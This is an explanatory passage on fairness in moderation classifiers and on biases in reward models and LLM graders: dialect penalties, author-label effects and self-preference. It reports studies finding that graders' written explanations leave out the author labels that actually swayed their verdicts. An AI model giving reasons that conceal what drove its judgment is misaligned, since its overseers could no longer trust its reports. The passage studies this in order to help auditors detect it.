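*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines *equalized odds*, a standard that a judge meets if it equalizes both rates. The paper also proposes a weaker standard, *equal opportunity*, which equalizes the error rate only for people who deserve the good outcome. In lending, those are the people who would repay. In moderation, they are the people who write harmless posts, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates.

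### Why the definitions conflict

In a hypothetical example, an AI judge reviews 2,000 posts from each of two groups. In Group A, 10% of the posts are harmful, and in Group B, 30% are. The judge has a recall of 70% and a precision of 80% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 200 | 600 |
| Harmful posts flagged | 140 | 420 |
| Harmless posts | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 35 | 105 |
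| False positive rate | 1.9% | 7.5% |

The judge is equally precise and catches the same share of harm in both groups, yet a harmless post from Group B is almost four times as likely to come down. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. Write p for the base rate, PPV for precision and TPR for the true positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

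The factor p/(1 − p) is the number of harmful posts for every harmless one. Multiplying it by recall (TPR) gives the number of harmful posts the judge flags for every harmless post. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags for every right one, gives the number of wrong flags per harmless post, which is the false positive rate. If precision (PPV) and recall are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too.

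An operator who wants equal false positive rates must therefore accept lower recall or lower precision in one of the groups. Lowering Group B's rate to 1.9% at the same precision would cut its recall from 70% to 18%. The operator could instead give both groups a false positive rate of 7.5% and a recall of 70%, but precision in Group A would then fall to 51%, with 135 harmless posts flagged instead of 35.

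Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The tool's developer replied that high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable. Equalizing the false positive rates while keeping precision the same would have meant failing to flag about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

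*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. The conditions are calibration within groups and two kinds of *balance*: harmless cases must have the same average score in each group, and so must harmful cases. No scoring method can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the judge predicts perfectly.

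The core of the proof is short. Let h be the average score of harmful posts and k the average score of harmless ones. In a calibrated group, scores average out to the base rate, so

p × h + (1 − p) × k = p, which gives k = p/(1 − p) × (1 − h).

Balance requires h and k to be the same in both groups. If p differs, the equation can hold in both groups only when h is 1 and k is 0, which is perfect prediction. A judge that nearly meets all three conditions must also be close to one of the two exceptions.

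The conflict can be severe for reclaimed slurs. The labels from Dorn and colleagues' annotators give base rates of 15.5% for in-group authors and 82.4% for out-group authors. At those rates, a judge with 90% precision and 70% recall for both groups would have a false positive rate of 1.4% for in-group authors and 36% for out-group authors. The gap would be much smaller for most kinds of content, because Dorn and colleagues chose ambiguous posts.

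Unequal error rates therefore don't prove discrimination. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were excellent. The first city's mayor could still complain that predicting an 80% chance of rain on the two sunny days drove tourists away, even though nobody could have picked out those days in advance.

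The comparison with posts is imperfect, because a post's harm usually doesn't depend on chance future events. Someone who read the thread and knew the people involved could often tell that a post was harmless. Better evidence would therefore reduce some of the judge's uncertainty, and the conflict shrinks as the judge's predictions get closer to perfect.

### What the author's group can repair

In the invented example of a hundred people posting "What a faggy martyr," the text-only score of 0.50 was calibrated overall but too high for in-group authors and too low for out-group authors. A judge that is given the author's group can produce calibrated scores for both, 0.05 and 0.80 respectively. The table compares the verdicts, using a threshold of 0.5 for the judge that is given the group.

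| | Text only, removes all | Text only, leaves all up | Sees the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts out of 100 | 50 | 50 | 14 |
| False positive rate, in-group | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate, out-group | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| True positive rate, in-group | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| True positive rate, out-group | 100% | 0% | 100% |

On these posts, the text-only judge has equal error rates across groups but is wrong half the time. The judge that is given the speaker's group makes far fewer mistakes, but it removes all twelve harmless posts by outsiders. Knowing the group corrects the scores but doesn't change the difference in base rates, so the definitions still conflict.

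Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a concern for fairness should affect how an operator uses predictions, for instance through different thresholds, but should not make the predictions less accurate. They therefore think it is a mistake to hide people's group from the judge, which is many people's first idea of fairness. In their example of college admissions, including variables such as race could make the outcome both more equitable and more efficient.

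Blinding can hurt the people it is meant to protect. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. A risk score that ignores gender therefore overstates women's risk and can lead judges to treat them too harshly. Wisconsin uses gender-specific risk assessment tools for this reason.

A compromise is to use the group during training but not when making decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, tested this on 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. They trained a classifier to hire men and women at similar rates without using gender in its decisions, and it favored long hair. It rejected some short-haired women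 whom an ordinary classifier would have hired, and hired some long-haired men whom the ordinary classifier would have rejected. Lipton and colleagues also prove that when hiring rates must match, separate thresholds for each group give the highest accuracy.

A moderation classifier could go wrong in the same way. If developers trained it to flag two dialects equally often but didn't give it the dialect as an input, it might learn to flag posts less often when they contain a few distinctive spellings. Speakers who used those spellings would benefit even if their posts were harmful, and speakers who wrote closer to standard English might be flagged more often than before.

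The case against blinding a judge to the speaker's group depends on how much the group affects whether a text is harmful. Blinding does no damage with "I saw his ass yesterday," where the group makes no difference, and does the most damage with reclaimed slurs.

### Separate thresholds for each group

When a score is calibrated, a threshold expresses how bad each kind of mistake is. Let R be the cost of removing a harmless post and L the cost of leaving up a harmful one. At a score of s, removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − s) × R, and leaving it up has an expected cost of s × L. Removal is the cheaper choice when

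s > R/(R + L).

An operator who considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed harmful post should use a threshold of 0.8. An operator who uses 0.8 for one group and 0.6 for another is treating a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a missed harmful post for the first group, but only one and a half times as bad for the second.

Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore usually prefer one threshold, applied to the most accurate scores available, so that people who pose similar risks are treated similarly. They accept exceptions when a decision affects people other than the one being judged, as when a university values a diverse student body. A platform might similarly argue that wrongly removing posts by a slur's targets does extra harm, because it silences the people the rule is meant to protect. That is a reason to set a higher threshold for removing their posts, but the platform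 should defend this choice as a judgment about harm rather than present it as a technical correction.

Separate thresholds are less controversial when they correct for miscalibrated scores. If a text-only judge gives one group's posts 0.8 when they should get 0.6, raising that group's threshold compensates for the error. Correcting the scores themselves has the same effect and also helps anyone else who uses them, such as a moderator who reviews the highest-scoring posts first.

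Hardt and colleagues show how to choose group thresholds for a judge without retraining it. The operator needs a set of labeled posts with each author's group, and calculates each group's false positive and false negative rates at every threshold. One threshold per group is enough to equalize false positive rates. Equalized odds, which requires both rates to match, is harder because there may be no useful pair of thresholds that achieves it. Hardt and colleagues then give each group two thresholds. The judge flags all posts that score above the upper threshold and none that score below the lower one. It flags posts in between at random, with probabilities chosen to make the rates match.

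They tried these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a hypothetical lender that wanted to lend only to people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The lender would make the most profit by setting a separate threshold for each racial group with no fairness requirement. The table shows how much of that profit it would keep under other rules.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
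|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity: the same share of non-defaulters in each group get loans | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| The same share of each group get loans | 69.8% |

Ignoring race cost this lender less than 1% of its profit, which weakens the argument against blinding. But among applicants who would not have defaulted, Black applicants found it much harder to get loans than white or Asian applicants. Equalized odds was expensive because the lender had to judge every group as inaccurately as the one its scores predicted worst.

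Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity and equalized odds give the lender a reason to improve its predictions, because the lender pays for the poor ones. This argument is weaker for content moderation. If a platform judges posts in a dialect inaccurately and raises the threshold to protect its speakers from wrongful removals, it misses more of the harmful posts in that dialect. This harms the people who read those posts, many of whom may speak the same dialect, and the platform may hardly notice.

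Group thresholds also raise practical difficulties, even if they are lawful. A platform rarely knows an author's group, and thresholds based on a weak proxy such as estimated dialect would often apply to the wrong people. Randomized verdicts are also hard to justify to authors, since two members of the same group could post the same words and get different results by chance.

### Calibrating for many groups at once

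Calibration within a few broad groups is a weak guarantee. If 10% of posts in a dialect are harmful, a judge could score every post in it at 0.10, regardless of content, and be perfectly calibrated for that dialect. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighborhood and ignores their income. The bank's scores can be calibrated for every race even though it turns away creditworthy people because of where they live.

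Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' remedy is *multicalibration*, which requires a score to be calibrated on every set in a large collection. The sets can overlap and can combine features, such as "posts in African American English that address a friend" or "posts by new accounts that quote someone else." Their algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Give every post a score of 0.5.
2. Choose a set of posts and a narrow band of scores, and look at the posts that belong to both.
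3. Compare the average score of these posts with the share that are harmful. If the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance, shift all of these scores by the difference.
4. Repeat until no sufficiently large combination of set and band needs a correction.

In the example of the hundred posts, the in-group authors' scores would move from 0.50 to 0.05 and the out-group authors' from 0.50 to 0.80. Each shift brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. The sum of squared errors falls by 40 × 0.45² = 8.1 for the in-group and 60 × 0.30² = 5.4 for the out-group. This sum can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop. The same reasoning explains why multicalibration hardly reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that applying it to an existing predictor either changes the scores little or makes them more accurate.

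The method does need a lot of labeled data. In the worst-case bound, doubling the number of sets adds little to the number of examples required, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. Halving the size of the smallest set multiplies it by about 2.8, so protecting small communities takes the most data.

The algorithm can correct scores only for sets it can identify. If a judge has no information about who wrote the hundred identical posts, it can't separate the forty from the sixty, and the score stays at 0.50. A builder who uses multicalibration therefore still has to decide whether to give the judge information about speakers.

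*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) measures how much difference it makes to name a group. It treats the known biases of LLM graders that choose the better of two answers as miscalibration within groups. For example, a grader that favors answers from its own family of models is overconfident whenever one of the two answers comes from that family. The paper's method, CaLLM, uses a numerical summary of the text to adjust the grader's confidence after the fact. On five benchmark datasets, it reduced miscalibration both for groups the researchers had specified and for groups they had not, and made the grader more accurate.

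The paper's main theorem explains how a correction can help a group that nobody has named. Part of the remaining bias depends on the product

(error that the summary misses) × (group membership that the summary misses),

so it vanishes if the summary captures either one completely. The paper also proves that this part can be large when the summary captures neither. A grader that always gives a confidence of 0.5 can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be off by up to 0.5 for a group that makes up 40% of cases. The forty in-group authors come close to this limit, since their score of 0.50 is 0.45 too high. Telling the calibrator which cases belong to the group removes this part of the bias, leaving only the tolerance that the operator has chosen.

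### Metrics for toxicity classifiers

An auditor who compares groups at one threshold may reach a different conclusion at another. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, developed measures that don't depend on the threshold. Three of them use AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random harmful comment above a random harmless one. The three measures differ in which groups the two comments come from.

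| Measure | Harmful comment | Harmless comment | A low value warns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | Poor judgment within the group |
| BPSN AUC | Not about the group | About the group | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC | About the group | Not about the group | Missed harm for the group |

The abbreviations stand for "background positive, subgroup negative" and the reverse, with "positive" meaning harmful. Each measure draws harmful and harmless comments separately, so base rates don't affect it. This matters because base rates differ widely. In Borkan and colleagues' dataset of 1.8 million comments, 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned gay people.

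In a test on 77,000 simple sentences, an early version of Perspective API had a BPSN AUC of 43% for the word "homosexual", so a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. Subgroup AUC was 98%, so the classifier could tell toxic from harmless sentences that contained the word, but it scored all of them too high. In a later version, after Google's developers added harmless examples to the training data, BPSN AUC rose to 91%.

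Borkan and colleagues' other two measures detect shifts that these three can miss. The *average equality gap* compares scores for the same kind of comment inside and outside the group. For harmless comments, it is

P(comment about the group scores higher) − 0.5,

which is 0 when neither tends to score higher and 0.5 when comments about the group always do. For "gay," it barely moved between the two versions, from 0.48 to 0.47, although BPSN AUC rose from 57% to 84%. Harmless sentences with the word still nearly always scored higher than other harmless sentences, but they less often scored higher than toxic ones.

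An operator can use these results to judge whether a separate threshold would help. When subgroup AUC is high and BPSN AUC is low, the group's scores are in the right order but too high, and a higher threshold or a recalibrated score can fix that. When subgroup AUC is low, no threshold will separate the group's harmful posts from its harmless ones well.

Good overall calibration can hide both problems. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a classifier on 160,000 comments from the same dataset and tested it on 20,000 others. The classifier's *expected calibration error*, the average gap between predicted and actual toxicity rates across 15 score bands, was 0.013 overall. But it ranged from 0.039 for comments that mention women to 0.144 for those that mention Jewish people.

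Small samples inflate these figures, because a band with two or three comments will rarely match its predicted rate even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Only 83 test comments mentioned Jewish people. If 60 of them fell in the lowest band and the rest were spread across ten others, chance alone would produce an error of roughly 0.07, about half of what Surana measured. The differences between training methods are more reliable, since every method was tested on the same comments.

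| | Ordinary training | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, no identity mentioned | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Extra calibration error, comments mentioning white people | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Extra calibration error, comments mentioning Black people | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| BPSN AUC, comments mentioning white people | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Harmless comments mentioning white people that score above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

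*Reweighting* gives examples from rare groups more influence in training, and *Group DRO* focuses training on the group where the classifier currently performs worst. Both raised BPSN AUC, so an auditor using only that measure would have considered them improvements. But reweighting roughly tripled the extra calibration error for comments that mention white or Black people, and Group DRO closed the gap mostly by making the scores unreliable for everyone. Under either method, a platform that automatically removed every comment scoring above 0.9 would wrongly remove about one in ten harmless comments that mention white people, compared with one in 200 under ordinary training.

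Surana also tried setting a separate threshold for each identity. The error rate for comments mentioning white people had been 19.9 percentage points higher than for comments mentioning no identity, and the new threshold reduced this gap only to 19.7 points. For comments mentioning Muslims, the gap grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points. The low subgroup AUC for comments mentioning white people, 76%, helps explain why changing the threshold did so little for them. The share of these comments that were toxic, at least 50 of 276 (18%), probably contributed too.

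Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers didn't solve the problem either. When Surana set aside the 30% of comments about which the classifier was least certain, its error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. But the gap for comments mentioning white people was still 11.4 points, because the classifier was often confident when it was wrong about those comments.

Both studies group comments by the identities mentioned in the text, regardless of who wrote it. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) defines its eight groups the same way in a multicalibration test on toxic comments. To measure how a judge treats speakers of a dialect, an operator would have to group the test posts by dialect instead.

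### When the labels are biased

All of these measures treat the labels as the truth, and this is the most serious objection to them. Suppose 10% of posts are harmful in each of two dialects, and annotators label every harmful post correctly. In one dialect, they also mislabel 10% of the harmless posts as harmful. The measured base rate in that dialect is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19.

A judge that copied these labels exactly would satisfy every definition in this section. Measured against them, it would be perfectly calibrated and have no false positives in either dialect. But it would actually flag one in ten harmless posts in one dialect and none in the other.

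Calibration can even introduce bias into a judge that had none. If the judge's scores correctly averaged 0.10 in both dialects, multicalibration would raise the average for the mislabeled dialect to 0.19 to match its labels. An operator who noticed the resulting false positives might then blame the difference in base rates and cite Chouldechova's identity as proof that the gap was unavoidable. The distortion could be far larger with the 2017 tweets that Sap and colleagues studied, because annotators had labeled most of the tweets in African American English offensive.

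Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration doesn't address unfair data. Equalizing error rates doesn't avoid the problem, since error rates are also calculated by comparing verdicts with labels. Hardt and colleagues warn that the outcome a model is trained to predict may be unreliable or biased, and Borkan and colleagues state that they assume reliable labels.

Records of past enforcement can be misleading even when every recorded violation is real. Suppose 10% of posts break the rules in each of two groups, but moderators check half of one group's posts and a quarter of the other's. They will record violations in 5% of the first group's posts and 2.5% of the second's. A judge trained on these records would learn that the first group is twice as likely to break the rules. If moderators then used the judge's scores to choose which posts to check, the new records would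 seem to confirm this.

Criminal justice researchers face the same difficulty, because they see arrests but not crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people recorded as law-abiding had probably reoffended. If police catch offenders from one group more often, comparisons of error rates between groups may be misleading. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe predicting violent offenses as a partial remedy, because arrests for them are thought to be less biased than arrests for minor drug use. A platform could similarly base conduct records on violations that leave little room for interpretation, such as links to malware, and give less weight to old removals for rudeness.

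Who does the labeling also matters. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) finds that when some groups are underrepresented among crowdsourced moderators, groups get unequal protection from comments they perceive as toxic. Labels can therefore be too lenient as well as too strict, and a group whose comments are wrongly removed may also be exposed to abuse that its own members would have recognized.

It is impossible to tell from statistics alone whether a difference in base rates is real. Hardt and colleagues construct two imaginary scenarios with the same relationship between group, score and outcome. The best score uses group membership directly in one scenario, and in the other it uses something like income, which predicts repayment and happens to differ between groups. Most people would judge the two scores differently, but no test based only on groups, scores and outcomes can tell them apart.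 Similarly, a dialect can have a high measured rate of harm because its speakers post more abuse or because annotators misread them, and the measured rate would be the same in either case.

*Statistical parity*, which requires a judge to flag the same share of each group's posts, doesn't use labels. It works badly as a requirement, because a judge could satisfy it by flagging harmful posts in one group and harmless ones in another. It is more useful as a warning, since a large gap in the share flagged gives an operator a reason to look at the posts before accepting that one group's posts are more harmful.

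That check needs posts drawn at random from everything each group wrote, because a sample of posts that users reported or a classifier flagged would repeat any bias in past enforcement. People who know the dialect should label the posts without seeing the old labels or scores. With 400 posts per group, the margin of error is about three percentage points for a base rate of 10% and four for one of 19%, enough to tell the two rates apart. If the new base rates are equal, the operator should correct the training labels and recalibrate the judge before setting any threshold.

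## Checking reward models and LLM graders for speaker effects

A moderation classifier's threshold makes many small errors harmless. If a post scores 0.20 and the threshold is 0.80, an extra 0.05 for the author's dialect doesn't change the decision. Reward models and LLM graders often have no threshold because they are used to pick the best of several answers, so a small bonus for one kind of author can decide any close comparison. They also evaluate exchanges with two speakers, the user who asks and the person or model that wrote the answer.

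### How a reward model's bias reaches the trained model

When developers train a language model with a reward model, an algorithm makes the kinds of answer that score high more likely. Developers also penalize the model for straying far from its original behavior, so that it doesn't learn to write odd text that happens to score well. If β is the strength of this penalty and r is the score, the ideal result of training, for any two answers A and B to the same prompt, is

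new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

Suppose a model initially replies in African American English half the time when users write in it, and in mainstream English otherwise. The reward model scores mainstream English answers 0.5 higher for the same content, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of a mainstream English answer by e^5, or about 148, so the model replies in African American English less than 1% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the optimum, but the example shows how a small, consistent preference in the reward model can lead a model to answer almost always in one dialect.

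The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a bias that shifts both scores equally doesn't affect the trained model. For example, if a reward model takes two points off every answer whenever the user writes in African American English, the deduction cancels out. A bias does affect the trained model if the reward model favors one dialect in the answers, or if it ranks answers less accurately when the user writes in a particular dialect.

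Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's choices between answers. The same formula describes the ideal result, with the annotators' preferences replacing the score.

### Ranking answers in African American English

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. It used software to translate the prompts and both answers into African American English. A reward model's accuracy is how often it scores the better answer higher, so guessing would give 50%.

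All 17 models did worse on the translated texts, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. Some of the new errors concerned safety. One model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but it reversed that ranking when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" For a question about blood test results, another model scored a cautious reply higher in the mainstream English version but an eager offer to interpret the results higher in the dialect version.

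The translation may have caused part of the drop. The software applies ten grammar rules and ten rules that respell words to match pronunciation. Dialect speakers who checked the respelling rules rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One translated answer spells "upload" as "uploat". Such strange spellings may make a reward model's scores erratic. A comparison with random typos, like the one Kim, Choi and Kim ran on image filters, would show how much of the drop is due to dialect.

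The test also differs from ordinary training because both answers were in African American English, whereas a language model usually answers in mainstream English whatever dialect the user writes in. The four-point loss therefore measures how much worse reward models are at ranking answers written in the dialect. It could be smaller or larger when only the prompt is in the dialect.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that the same answer received in each dialect. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher. The average effect was almost as large when the prompt was in African American English (0.57 standard deviations) as when it was in mainstream English (0.62). By the formula above, training on these scores would steer conversations toward mainstream English, whichever dialect the user wrote in.

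The result looks much less certain with text that people wrote. On 2,365 tweets and other texts in African American English, each paired with a human translation, six models significantly preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African American English and two had no clear preference. This test is also imperfect, because the texts had no prompts and were unlike the answers that reward models normally score. But it suggests that the unanimous preference in the first test was partly due to machine translation.

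Users may not object to the steering. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is the clearer harm, because people who ask a medical question in their own dialect don't want a worse answer.

### A dialect gap that changes with the task

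Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, used a different test on ten reward models. It takes a reasoning problem in two dialects and attaches the same correct answer to both. The *paired reward gap* is

gap = r(problem in standard English, answer) − r(problem in African American English, answer).

If a reward model responded only to meaning, the gap would be zero. For eight of the ten models, the average gap differed significantly from zero, but its direction depended on the task.

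| Task | Average gap | Higher score when the problem is in |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | Standard English |
| Math | +0.04 (not significant) | Neither |
| Logic | −0.08 | African American English |
| Planning | −0.14 | African American English |

The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The averages combine models that score on different scales, so a few models with wide scales may dominate them. Yang reports that every model's preference changed direction between tasks. Further training could also reverse the preference. In one family of reward models, the gap was +0.41 for a version built on a basic language model and −0.19 for a version built on one trained to follow instructions.

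This rules out a uniform penalty for African American English, at least on reasoning problems. But the gap compares one answer across two prompts, and training compares two answers to one prompt. A builder who wants to know what the trained model will learn needs a worse answer as well, and should compare the *margin* between the two:

margin = r(prompt, better answer) − r(prompt, worse answer).

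Suppose a reward model gives the better answer 2.0 and the worse one 1.0 when the prompt is in standard English. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5 when the same prompt is in African American English, the paired reward gap is 0.5, but the better answer still leads by 1.0, so the trained model learns the same preference from both prompts. If the scores are 2.0 and 2.2, the paired gap for the better answer is zero, but the model learns to give dialect speakers the worse answer.

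Yang and Mire et al. both argue that these biases reach the models that developers train. The formula and the measured scores support this claim, but neither study tested it by training a model, so the size of the effect in a finished chatbot is unknown.

Models that accept speech can also respond to a user's accent. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared speech models' replies to users with six accents. An LLM grader rated LFM2-Audio's replies to a Southern British accent as the most helpful and those to an Eastern European accent as the least, a gap of 0.59 points. For Qwen3-Omni, the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated accents was only 0.14. Almost nine in ten comparisons of the replies' respectfulness were ties, so any disadvantage lay in the quality of the advice. But when the grader picked the best and worst reply from a group instead of scoring each one, no accent differed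 significantly from mainstream American English.

### Telling a grader who wrote the text

An LLM grader may receive information about the author in a line of the prompt, a byline or a document's metadata. The simplest way to measure its effect is to keep two answers the same and swap their labels. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, did this with 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair they added invented labels, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." They then calculated the *verdict shift rate*. For the labels "expert" and "unknown source," it is

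P(picks answer 1 | answer 1 has the expert label) − P(picks answer 1 | answer 2 has the expert label).

GPT-4o picked the first answer 62% of the time when that answer had the expert label and 44% when the second answer had it, a shift of 18 points. "Human" beat "unknown" by 7 points and "LLM" beat "unknown" by 4, so the labels ranked expert, human, LLM, unknown.

Parts of this order are more certain than others. The researchers inferred that experts rank above other humans because the expert label had a bigger advantage over "unknown." They tested the expert label only with GPT-4o on the Reddit questions. The advantage of "LLM" over "unknown" was four or five verdicts in a hundred in each test, and chance alone would produce a result that lopsided at least 6% of the time. But all four tests, on two graders and two kinds of text, pointed the same way.

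*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six graders and more labels. The table shows the shifts on the short stories in percentage points.

| Grader | "Human" over "LLM" | "Educated" over "uneducated" | Explanations that mention the education label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 19 | 3.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
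| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 74 | 13.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

Gender labels for the author changed verdicts by at most six points, in no consistent direction, and ethnicity labels had similarly small effects. Developers may have trained these models to ignore gender and ethnicity but not education.

The graders also had to explain each verdict, and at most 2% of their explanations mentioned whether a human or an LLM had written the text. In the 2025 experiment, none did. The graders instead credited the winner's clarity or completeness. On the Reddit questions, however, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, even though that label shifted its verdicts by only three points. An auditor therefore can't find label effects by reading a grader's reasons or by asking whether the author mattered.

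The verdict shift rate can also understate the effect, because it is a net figure. If swapping the labels moves 20 of 100 verdicts toward the expert and 14 away, the rate is 6 percentage points, even though the swap changed 34 verdicts.

### Small averages and large effects

These graders date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones respond less strongly on average. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to score the writing in four of the author's own documents from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_Claude." Each model scored every combination of document and filename 152 times.

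When a filename contained an AI model's name instead of the author's first name or something neutral, GPT-6.1 Sol scored the document 0.09 points lower on average, Gemini 4 Argon scored it 0.20 lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored it 0.12 higher. These averages combine much larger differences on individual documents, some in opposite directions. Sonnet scored one document 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude instead of a rival model, and another 0.56 points lower. The difference averaged −0.10 over the four documents. Gemini gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" on one document and 0.35 less on another. The largest effect of a filename on a single document was 0.85 points, nearly half the gap between Sonnet's average scores for the best and worst documents.

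Four documents are too few to show how common such reversals are, so Popov ran a second experiment on 90 texts written by AI models. All three graders scored texts about 0.12 points lower, on average, when the filename named an AI instead of a person. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini, a little over 60% of the variation in scores that labels caused came from a consistent preference for some labels over others. For Sonnet, only 18% did, and the rest came from labels affecting different texts differently.

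The effect also depended on how Sonnet received the document. With one document, the Claude filename raised Sonnet's average score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was part of the prompt. In a separate setup with different tools, including the filename in the prompt made no difference, but the Claude filename lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49 when Sonnet opened an uploaded file. A builder therefore has to test the grader in the system that will use it.

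### Graders that favor their own model's text

Many developers use a language model to grade answers from several models, including itself. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models to get better or worse at recognizing their own summaries. The better a model recognized its summaries, the more it favored them. The researchers took this as initial evidence that graders favor their own text because they recognize it.

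A grader that picks its own answer may simply be right, though. Researchers can rule this out by looking only at questions where the grader's own answer is worse. But those are often questions the grader doesn't understand, so it may be choosing almost at random. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the grader's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and having the grader choose again.

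On one set of general questions, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own inferior answer 39.1% of the time and another model's inferior answer about 32% of the time, so only 6.8 points of the 39.1% were self-preference. The same adjustment reduced Gemma 2 9B's figure from 43.5% to 22.9% and put some models below zero. About half of the earlier results that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined lost statistical significance. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the grader's uncertainty, but its abstract uses the same percentage for the results that remained significant, so it is safer to rely on the individual comparisons.

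Those models are mostly small or old. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which. The paper compares the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. The first two columns below follow from its results.

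| Grader | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from the other graders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

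All eight graders ranked their own answers higher than the other graders did, by 1.22 places on average. These differences aren't fully comparable, because some graders' answers were already ranked near the top. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first almost every time, but the other graders ranked them second on average, so the difference could hardly have been larger. GPT-5.6 Sol could have raised its own answers much further, since the other graders ranked them between fourth and fifth on average.

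The graders may have been right. A model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it as an author and reward it as a grader, and the drug may in fact be the best. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgments. But the result matters even if every grader applied its best judgment, because a developer who used GPT-5.6 Sol as the only grader would conclude that Sol writes some of the best answers, while seven other models would rank those answers lower.

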